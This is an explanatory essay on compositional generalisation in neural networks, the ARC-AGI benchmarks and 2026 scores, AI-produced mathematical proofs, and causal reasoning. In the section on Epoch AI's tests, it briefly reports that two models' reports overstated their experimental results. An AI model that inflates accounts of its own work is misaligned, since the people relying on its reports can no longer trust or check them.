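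*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addressed a weakness in the "jump" test by testing networks on phrases left out of training, such as "jump around right", whose words they had already seen in other combinations. The networks still did not learn to combine words systematically, according to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). Convolutional networks did better, but their errors were not systematic. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) substantially improved the results on "jump" with a network that people had designed to handle word order and word meaning separately, much as people had supplied the structure in Smolensky's scheme.

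### Training a network to combine

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard network could learn to combine words about as well as people do. They first tested people, whose abilities earlier writers had mostly taken for granted, using an invented language in which four words name colours and three repeat or rearrange them. For one participant, "dax" might be red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is three red circles. "Blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

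Twenty-five people saw 14 examples and then translated ten new phrases, with the examples still on the screen. They got 80.7% right. Many of their mistakes came from translating word by word, as if "fep" were another colour, or from keeping the original order where "kiki" should have reversed it.

Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. They gave it 100,000 short lessons, each with a new, randomly generated language. A word that meant "red" in one lesson might mean "repeat twice" in the next, so memorising meanings did not help. In each lesson, the network received a set of examples and a new phrase as a single input, and training adjusted its weights to improve its answer. For the final test, they froze the weights and gave it the language that the people had learned.

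| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that were word-by-word translations | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from sampling the network's answers in proportion to the probabilities it gave them. When it always chose its most probable answer, the best version got everything right. A variant of the method also reduced the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99% to 0.2%. It did not help with SCAN's longer sequences, where the network got every answer wrong.

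The network's human-like errors are less impressive than its accuracy, because Lake and Baroni included such errors in its training. They replaced some of the correct answers with word-by-word translations and misapplied rules, about as often as people had made such mistakes. Without these examples, the network might not have developed these biases. A symbolic model given the rules and the same biases predicted people's answers equally well. In a second experiment, participants guessed the meanings of phrases without seeing any examples. After training on other participants' guesses, the network predicted people's responses better than the symbolic model did.

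### Whether practice answers the argument

One objection is that Lake and Baroni trained the network on the skill they tested. Its training languages did not include the test language, but they had the same form, with four colour words and three function words. To test how far the skill extended, Goodale and Mascarenhas kept Lake and Baroni's examples and generated 100 random phrases to translate. The network got 51 right and 25 wrong no matter how they assigned words to colours.

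One of the difficult phrases amounts to "red surround blue after blue thrice", which should give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network got it right only 46% of the time, or 64% when the researchers shuffled the examples. Its success also depended on which colour it had seen only in isolation. With the examples in their original order, it was right 62% of the time if that colour was green and 16% if it was yellow.

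The network was equally inconsistent at repetition. Its training included rules that produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a new word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times", or even one that left a colour unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although its training had included repeating three and five times. Nobody has given people these extra tests, but it would be very surprising if they failed to repeat a colour four times.

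Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, defend training networks specifically to combine words in new ways. They argue that ordinary training gives a network neither a reason to do this nor a chance to practise, so researchers who see it fail may underestimate what it could learn. Lake and Baroni add that people practise too. Children get better at learning and combining words as they grow up, and mathematics and logic take years of schooling. Irie and Lake think that language models may get similar practice from varied text, because they have to use what came earlier to predict what comes next.

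This is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but not to the evidence that the skill is narrow. Practice is a legitimate way to learn a skill, and *Human-like systematic generalization* shows that a standard network without built-in symbols can learn this one over a limited range. Lake and Baroni say that their method fails when a new lesson is a different kind from the training lessons. Practice could also be part of the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since it pushes a network towards systematic behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee it, as the gap at four repetitions shows.

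### Telling a new combination from a stored one

A combination may look new only because its labels have changed. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation with those of the 100,000 training languages, ignoring which words and colours each language used. For 179 of the 200, the same set of rules had already occurred in training. A network could do well on those 179 by recognising a stored set of rules and reading the new labels off the examples. Only the other 21 languages test whether it can handle a new set of rules, so evaluators should score them separately.

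Anyone judging whether a model has combined familiar parts in a new way also has to identify the largest parts it saw in training. In SCAN's random test, the commands were new but almost all of their halves were familiar, so a network that had stored the halves only had to learn how to join them. Testing whether it can also build the halves requires removing some of them from the training data, as Lake and Baroni did with phrases that combine "jump" with other words.

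Testers don't have access to a commercial language model's training data, but they can invent words, define them in the prompt and assign their meanings at random. If the model has learned the rule, it should do equally well however the meanings are assigned. A large difference, like the one between yellow and green, indicates that it relies on something else. Testers can also draw combinations at random from a set too large for anyone to have written out. There are more than a billion ways to choose 12 instructions from a list of 36, so a model will almost never have seen a particular selection.

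A model may answer a new combination wrongly because it got one of the parts wrong, so the tester should measure each part separately. If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and combining the steps adds no difficulty, it should get both right about 81% of the time. A score of 40% would mean that combining the steps caused extra errors. The SCAN networks handled "jump" on its own and could apply "twice" to other verbs, so their 1.2% score was a failure to combine.

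### Language models and the number of parts

Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4 on the task from their 2023 study, and it got 58% right. GPT-4 is now old, and current models constantly combine familiar operations in new programs and proofs. They are less reliable when a task has many parts.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 simultaneous instructions on matters such as format, wording and the number of sentences. The more instructions a model had, the less often it satisfied them all. With few instructions, models did better than one would predict by multiplying their success rates on the individual instructions. With twelve, they did only about one percentage point better than predicted. Small error rates compound, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that follows each instruction 95% of the time would satisfy all twelve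 only about half the time. Some failures occurred together, mostly because one error broke several instructions. For example, a model that wrote the wrong number of sentences broke every instruction that depended on that number. This pattern suggests that the models made separate errors that added up, rather than that they were unable to combine instructions.

*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar decline in problem solving. When the researchers joined pairs of problems into single problems, there were fewer that the model solved on every attempt, even if both parts were easy separately. Some decline is inevitable when the model must get two steps right, so this result alone does not show that joining the problems created a new difficulty.

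One remedy is to avoid giving the model the whole task at once. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, did this by changing the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do. In an ordinary harness, the model rereads a record of everything it has done, and as the record grows, it looks less and less like the model's training examples. In their harness, a long document stays in a file. The main model writes a program that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. Each copy gets a short, familiar task, even if the whole task is longer than anything in training.

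Zhang and colleagues trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, with and without this harness, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Without the harness, the model often did better during training, but much of the improvement did not carry over to the longer tasks. With the harness, it did about as well on the long tasks as on the short ones. Training with the harness also helped with a different subject. A system that had learned to search a collection for texts in a similar writing style became better at finding similar mathematics problems, because it could divide the work in the same way.

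Fodor and Pylyshyn could claim this result as support, since the network handles the pieces and a program with explicit symbols combines them (an arrangement called a neurosymbolic system). But a network also wrote the program, and training improved its ability to write such programs. People similarly rely on symbols outside their heads when they plan a long calculation and carry it out on paper. Testing the model with its harness shows what the technology can do, but finding out whether the network itself can combine parts also requires testing it without one.

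## Testing a model on problems it has not met

A system that combines familiar instructions well may still fail when it has no instructions and must work out what a new problem requires. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of intelligence should focus on such problems. A high score at chess or translation shows only skill at that task, and developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

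### Chollet's measure and the ARC puzzles

For a single task, the core of his formula is a fraction:

$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

The generalisation difficulty, $GD$, is the share of the task's solution that the training examples do not supply. $P$, for priors, is the share the learner had at the start, and $E$ is the relevant new information it received while learning. The full formula also allows for the level of skill and averages over many tasks. Suppose two programs learn a card game equally well, with $GD$ at 0.8 and $P$ at 0.1 for both. If the first needed 0.3 units of experience and the second needed 1.5, the first scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.3), or 2, and the second scores 0.8/(0.1 + 1.5), or 0.5. Experience can exceed 1 because information that the learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it is presented. When the training examples supply the whole solution, $GD$ is zero, so the score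 is also zero, no matter how accurate the answers are.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's score does. Chollet instead designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that keep priors and experience small and roughly equal for every solver. Case and Danger describe the format in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, one grid before a change and one after, and the solver must find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, and the rules use only ideas nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

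An invented puzzle in this format might go as follows:

1. The first grid contains a blue bar of three cells and a single red cell. Afterwards the bar is red and the single cell has gone.
2. The second grid contains a green square of four cells and a single yellow cell. Afterwards only the square remains, and it is yellow.
3. The third grid contains a purple L-shape of five cells, an orange pair and a single grey cell. Afterwards only the L-shape remains, and it is grey.
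4. The test grid contains an orange cross of five cells, a blue bar of three and a red pair.

After the first step, a solver might suppose that everything turns red. The second step rules that out, and the larger shape now seems to take the colour of the other one. The third step has two other shapes, and the largest shape takes the colour of the smaller one. The rule seems to be to keep the largest shape, paint it the colour of the smallest and erase the rest, which makes the answer a red cross.

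The examples also allow a different answer. In all three, the smallest shape was a single cell, so a rule that keeps only shapes of exactly one cell would fit them equally well. The test grid has no single cells, so that rule would erase everything in it. People choose the red cross because "smallest" seems more natural to them than "exactly one cell", so the puzzle tests whether a system has a similar inductive bias as well as whether it can reason.

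The first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, included puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, left those out and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or goal. The player has to act to find out what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took when they first played the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that human baseline.

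### How the scores rose

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also holds a yearly contest in which programs must run offline on limited hardware, which excludes the leading commercial models. In 2024 the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The next year's contest used ARC-AGI-2, and the winner scored 24.03%, costing about 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers had checked the puzzles' difficulty and that people with no prior training could solve all of them.

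ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the foundation's 85% target. Tufa Labs won the separate contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the highest-scoring systems, which uses an open language model compressed to fit the contest's hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another process inspects and revises their answers. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and the scripts it may reuse. Its weights never change during a game, so everything it learns about that game is in its files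 and its current input. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

The large commercial models have done even better. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for most of the standard-harness column, which comes from Faisal.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, highest listed |
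|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March, the best model scored 0.51%, so the games went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about six months.

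It is hard to know how much of the rise in scores reflects better learning. The Decoder attributed models' success on earlier tests to relentless optimisation by AI laboratories. A developer can generate thousands of artificial ARC-style puzzles and train a model on them. This greatly increases $E$ in Chollet's measure, but the published score does not show it because it records only the answers. Very specialised practice evidently helps, since a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

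Models that do well on the puzzles are also not reliably good at the games. In November 2026, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If the puzzles measured a general ability to learn new rules, a model with those scores should manage at least some of the games. The games also require exploration and memory, so the gap does not prove that the puzzle scores came from specialised practice, but it does show that they should not be read as a measure of general learning ability. The strongest models give better evidence of that ability because they do well on all three tests.

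### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both scores on the day of the launch. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model keep notes of its choice but discards its reasoning after each action. The other harness, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the oldest part.

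In the standard harness, increasing Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also lowered the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. Effort hardly mattered in the adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Since that setting left so little reasoning to preserve, most of the adapter's gain probably came from its continuous record of the game. Astra's main difficulty in the standard harness was therefore retaining what it had learned, more than learning it.

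The title of Constantin's article goes too far, though, because similar help left the earlier model far behind Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Sol's score tripled, a larger gain in proportion than Astra's, but it had started so low that it still ended well below half. Constantin is right about a comparison that spread widely at the launch, which set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% although Sol had used the standard harness. On that harness the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, about eightfold. (OpenAI also revised five of the metrics it had published at the launch.)

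OpenAI argued from Sol's results that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard harness leaves out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize's policy is sensible for ranking models against one another, but the adapter is fairer for comparing a model with people, because it lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, as the human players could.

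A harness can supply a strategy as well as memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that has the model write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it reached 99% on the public games. This figure is inflated because the researchers used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. People also devised the harness's strategy, which is to play as a physicist would, by writing down a law and testing it. The score is therefore good evidence that the model can write and revise such programs, but weaker evidence that it would have thought of doing so.

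ARC Prize reports that Astra, by contrast, developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning actions. In one game its notes began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which recorded the level, the direction a central hub faced and the lengths of the numbered mechanisms. Other lines listed what each control did. ARC Prize calls these notes a compact symbolic world model. A world model is an internal representation of how an environment is arranged and changes, which a system can use to predict or plan. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so its rules were evidently good enough to plan with.

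### Open problems in mathematics

People can solve every ARC game, and the designers know the rules. But nobody knew how to solve the open problems in mathematics that AI systems have settled since September 2026, so the training data can't have contained a complete solution to any of them.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows that a fluid, as the equations describe it, can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is equivalent to one agent working nonstop for about a century. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. Faisal attributes that proof to the mathematician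 Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

These problems are far harder than any in a benchmark, but their solutions can still draw on existing ideas. A leading model's training data include most published mathematics, including partial results and promising methods. In the dispute over Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work that he and Alpöge had done. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did an enormous amount of difficult mathematics but had help choosing the approach, which is often the hardest part.

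It would be difficult to explain all the results this way, because there are so many. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, counts 722 papers in 372 subcategories, which OpenAI released at once on 6 October. They include a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and solutions to several problems that Häggström had failed to solve in the 1990s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he writes of "clever new ideas" in the papers, and has no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them. A system that had only rearranged published arguments would be unlikely to produce much that specialists could use in this way.

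Computer checking removes the doubt that the proofs might be fluent nonsense. A proof in a language such as Lean contains every definition and step in a form that leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. A small program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. Checking also lets the model find and replace bad steps, so small slips don't ruin a long proof as they can ruin a long Tower of Hanoi solution.

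The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem people care about. For example, Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, for convenience. Someone who forgets this may write a statement that looks deep but is true for a trivial reason. Mathematicians therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, though this is much less work than reading the proof.

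OpenAI has disclosed little about how its model found the October results. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that outsiders know nothing about the architecture, the training or the failure rate, or whether the system wrote each proof in one attempt or revised it many times with Lean. The failure rate matters because the number of published papers doesn't show how many problems the model attempted. Solving most of 800 famous problems would suggest a general ability to do mathematics, but if the model had attempted 100,000, it might have solved only those that happened to suit its methods.

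According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and the Lean version followed the next day. So the models apparently did not need to reach that proof by trial and error against the Lean checker. They may still have learned to reason from many earlier rounds of checking, since developers can use the result of a Lean check as the reward in reinforcement learning.

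### Work that is harder to check

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on less tidy new problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised. The human method was not in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol's best idea produced 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable's produced 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their training data included the human method, so the task no longer tested whether they could invent it.

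The second test, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), used tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models met the group's standard for its employees on any task. Graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the group's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

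These results are surprising next to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI's results in mathematics came from an internal model, and in the Navier–Stokes case from thousands of agents working together, whereas Epoch AI tested publicly available models with far smaller budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were also no longer the latest models when their results appeared. The gap would probably be smaller if the same system did both kinds of work.

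Differences in how easily results can be checked probably explain some of the rest. A computer can check a step in a proof in a moment, so a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the ones that work. Testing a training method also gives a clear answer, but each experiment takes time and money, so a system can make fewer attempts. A research report has no automatic test, so the model has to rely on its own judgement of what matters. Epoch AI's finding that models favour their own work suggests that this judgement is poor. A system with weak judgement can still do well in mathematics if a checker corrects it.

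### Who can claim the symbols

Marcus has argued since well before 2018 that neural networks need explicit symbols to reason beyond their training examples. When ARC Prize published Astra's notes, he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models in some of its most impressive work. He also expected the model to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI could do ten tasks, and by September 2026 he knew of no system that had done any of them.

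In October, Marcus applied the same doubt to mathematics. He said OpenAI's system might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work in any other field. He thinks too little has been published to tell which. Epoch AI's tests give some support to his expectation about open-ended work. They fit less well with the idea that the abilities are confined to checkable fields, since even Astra's 65% on Epoch AI's tasks shows considerable ability outside those fields.

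One can accept everything Marcus says about the usefulness of symbols and still deny that Astra vindicates him. In 2018 he argued that deep learning would have to work alongside other techniques, and the usual proposal was for people to build the symbolic part. But as far as anyone has reported, nobody gave Astra a language for describing game mechanics. A network trained by gradient descent, first on text and then by reinforcement, developed its own shorthand when it had a notepad and a task for which shorthand was useful. On this reading, learning produced the symbols, and engineers should train networks on harder problems instead of designing symbolic modules for them. Yang and colleagues' discovery of symbol-like mechanisms inside Llama3-70B also supports this reading, since nobody had built those in either.

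Marcus could reply that the training text was full of algebra, logic and computer code, which are symbol systems that people had refined over centuries. That is true, but people also learn algebra from teachers and books, and nobody concludes that a mathematician's brain must contain a separate module that an engineer installed. His stronger argument is that Lean and the interpreter that runs the programs in Frieder's contest entry are symbolic systems that people wrote by hand. A network that depends on such a tool for its results is a neurosymbolic system in the ordinary sense, whether a person or the network came up with the programs.

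Case and Danger wrote a program that uses no neural network and searches for the shortest set of symbolic rules that reproduces the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking about 30 seconds of ordinary computing and $0.000035 for each, which makes it several thousand times cheaper than the 2025 winner. Combined with that winner's network, the program scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that symbolic search and neural networks work better together than apart. Contest entries built around a language model that writes its own programs have since scored nearly three times as high, which suggests that the combination works best when the network learns to produce the symbolic part.

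Part of the dispute is therefore about who deserves credit. Marcus was right that explicit rules and programs would be valuable, and the best systems of 2026 offer little support for critics who thought networks could do without them. He was much less right about where the rules would come from. Whether a particular model depends on its symbols is a separate question. Researchers could test this by changing one line of Astra's notes, such as which control turns the hub, and checking whether its next moves contain the errors that would follow from the altered rule. If they did, the notes would be part of how Astra solves the game. If its moves stayed the same, the notes would do little more than describe a process that runs elsewhere in the network.

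## Testing whether a model understands causes

A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down won't make it rain. Someone who knows this has a causal model, a representation of what causes what that lets them work out the effect of an action. A system that has only learned that low readings go with rain can predict the weather equally well from an untouched barometer, but its predictions become unreliable if someone moves the needle. Marcus included the failure to distinguish causation from correlation among his ten concerns about deep learning, and Lake and colleagues had already made causal models central to their account of human intelligence.

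### Pattern recognition and model building

Lake and colleagues contrast two views of learning. In one, learning is finding patterns in data, such as the arrangements of pixels that go with the label "cat". In the other, it is building models of the world, which the learner can use to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. They think that human learning is mostly model building and that the networks of 2016 mostly recognised patterns. One of those networks identified the aeroplane in a news photograph of a crash but missed that it was crashing, and gave the caption "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport".

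Lake and colleagues list the ingredients a human-like machine would need. Two of them are abilities infants show very early, one of which is intuitive physics. At two months, infants expect objects to persist, to move along continuous paths, to hold together and not to pass through one another. By about six months, they expect liquids, but not solids, to get through some barriers. Lake and colleagues favour the hypothesis that the mind runs something like the physics engine of a video game, a rough simulation of objects and forces. Someone looking at a tower of wooden blocks can judge whether it will fall, and also what would happen if some blocks were made of lead, if two were glued together, or if somebody bumped the table. All of these judgments can be made with a single simulation. A network called PhysNet matched people at judging whether real towers of two to four cubes would fall,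 but it had trained on at least 100,000 scenes and could make only that kind of judgment.

The other early ability is intuitive psychology, which means treating people and animals as agents with goals and beliefs. Suppose one figure moves towards a box and another blocks its way. Observers usually think the second figure is hindering the first. But if the box contains something dangerous that the first figure doesn't know about, the second is protecting the first. If the first figure knows about the danger and wants the box anyway, the second is being paternalistic. A system that relied on visual cues would need a new exception for every such variation, whereas one that represented goals and beliefs could work out each case.

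Three more ingredients concern learning. Causal models help learners decide which features matter. For example, wood and banknotes both burn, but people connect burning more closely with wood because of what they use wood for. Compositionality lets a learner assemble a model of an unfamiliar vehicle from wheels, a platform and handlebars. Learning to learn uses experience with earlier tasks to speed up later ones. Lake and colleagues argue that these three work best together, and use handwritten characters and the video game Frostbite to show how quickly people learn with these ingredients.

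The last ingredient is fast inference. Working through a detailed model takes time, yet people understand a scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggest that the brain learns to guess the model's output without running it, and they think neural networks are well suited to this. They also propose a test for networks that predict how balls bounce in a box. If such a network has learned something like Newton's mechanics, its predictions should still be accurate with more balls, balls of other shapes, and boxes that are larger or tilted.

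### Whether people have to build the models in

The journal published the article with 27 commentaries. Most commentators liked the list of ingredients but disagreed about where a machine should get them. The most important reply came from DeepMind, whose game-playing program Lake and colleagues had criticised. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) accepted that human-like intelligence depends on rich internal models but wanted machines to learn those models with as little human engineering as possible. Engineers can build in physics because they can draw on a mature science, but no such science exists for Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

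Botvinick and colleagues also answered the complaint that networks need extensive training before they can learn a new character quickly. Lake and colleagues' program came with knowledge of pen strokes, but its designers had acquired that knowledge over years of reading and writing, so in that sense the program depended on their training. Botvinick and colleagues added that a model is valuable for the actions it supports and need not be true in every detail. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is accurate enough for catching a ball but too crude for particle physics.

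The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Joseph Blass took nearly the opposite view, concluding that networks shaped entirely by massive amounts of data could not explain how any animal begins to learn. Some animals raised in controlled conditions can keep track of a hidden object the first time they see one disappear, so they can't have learned to do so from such data.

Other commentators thought Lake and colleagues had made human knowledge sound too orderly. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford pointed out that people feel they understand how a fridge stays cold until somebody asks them to explain it. They compared everyday knowledge to case law, in which people extend precedents to new cases without any consistent theory. Marcus and Ernest Davis objected to the physics engine in particular. If you carry small animals in a closed steel box, you know they will stay inside, although you could not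 simulate their movements. A physics engine also handles a gyroscope as easily as a falling tower, but most people find gyroscopes baffling.

Lake's group replied that the mind's physics engine would be much coarser than a physicist's description, and that a sketchy idea of a fridge can still be a causal model with gaps. This reply works better for the fridge than for the steel box, where people seem to reason from a general rule about containers without simulating anything. The group took no firm position on where these abilities come from, but doubted that gradient descent in a fairly generic network would produce genuine intuitive physics, intuitive psychology or compositionality. They thought it might take a search through many different network designs, more like evolution.

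The doubt that learned models can be compositional now looks too strong, since transformers trained by gradient descent write long programs and proofs. DeepMind's emphasis on learning has generally worked well. But a system could write such programs and proofs and still understand causes poorly, so causal understanding has to be tested separately.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions about causes. Seeing means asking what we can infer about one thing from observing another. Doing means asking what would happen if we acted. Imagining means asking what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently.

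For example, suppose that a gardener has 1,000 plants and fertilises half of them. Of the 500 fertilised plants, 400 flower, and of the other 500, only 100 do. If $X = 1$ means that a plant gets fertiliser and $Y = 1$ means that it flowers, then

$$P(X=1)=0.5,\qquad P(Y=1\mid X=1)=0.8,\qquad P(Y=1\mid X=0)=0.2$$

The gardener's records fit two explanations. The fertiliser may make the plants flower. Or it may do nothing, and the gardener fertilised exactly the plants that stand in the sun. In that case sunlight is a hidden cause of both the fertilising and the flowering, and 80% of sunny plants and 20% of shaded ones flower with or without fertiliser.

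The two explanations differ about what will happen if the gardener fertilises everything. Pearl writes this action as $do(X=1)$, to distinguish it from merely observing that $X$ is 1. If fertiliser is the cause, then $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1)) = 0.8$. If sunlight is the cause, half of the plants are still in the shade, so

$$P(Y=1\mid do(X=1)) = 0.5\times 0.8 + 0.5\times 0.2 = 0.5$$

| | Fertiliser is the cause | Sunlight is the hidden cause |
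|---|---|---|
| Fertilised plants that flower, in the records | 80% | 80% |
| Unfertilised plants that flower, in the records | 20% | 20% |
| Plants that flower if the gardener fertilises all of them | 80% | 50% |

A program trained on these records would learn to predict flowers for fertilised plants and none for the rest, and it would be right 80% of the time. If the gardener then fertilised every plant, the program would predict flowers for all of them. It would still be right 80% of the time if fertiliser caused the flowering, but only 50% of the time if sunlight did. No test on more plants from the original garden could have distinguished these two cases.

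Questions about what would have happened need even more information. Suppose an experiment shows that fertiliser raises the share of plants that flower from 20% to 80%, and one plant that got no fertiliser did not flower. Whether it would have flowered with fertiliser depends on how individual plants respond. If 20% of plants flower regardless, 60% flower only with fertiliser and 20% never flower, then the plant belongs to one of the last two groups, and the probability that it would have flowered is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If instead 80% flower only with fertiliser and 20% flower only without it, the plant would certainly have flowered. Experiments with fertiliser cannot distinguish these two cases, because both would produce the same results.

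According to the causal hierarchy theorem, even perfect knowledge of every observable frequency is almost always insufficient to answer every question about the effects of actions. Richens and Everitt (2024) cite this theorem and compare it with their own in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A learner can overcome the limit the theorem describes by adding assumptions or data. The gardener, for example, could record which plants stand in the sun and compare fertilised and unfertilised plants within each group, if each group contained both. But the gardener would need some reason to think that sunlight was the only hidden cause.

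### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind asked what an agent must know to make good decisions when its environment changes. They proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

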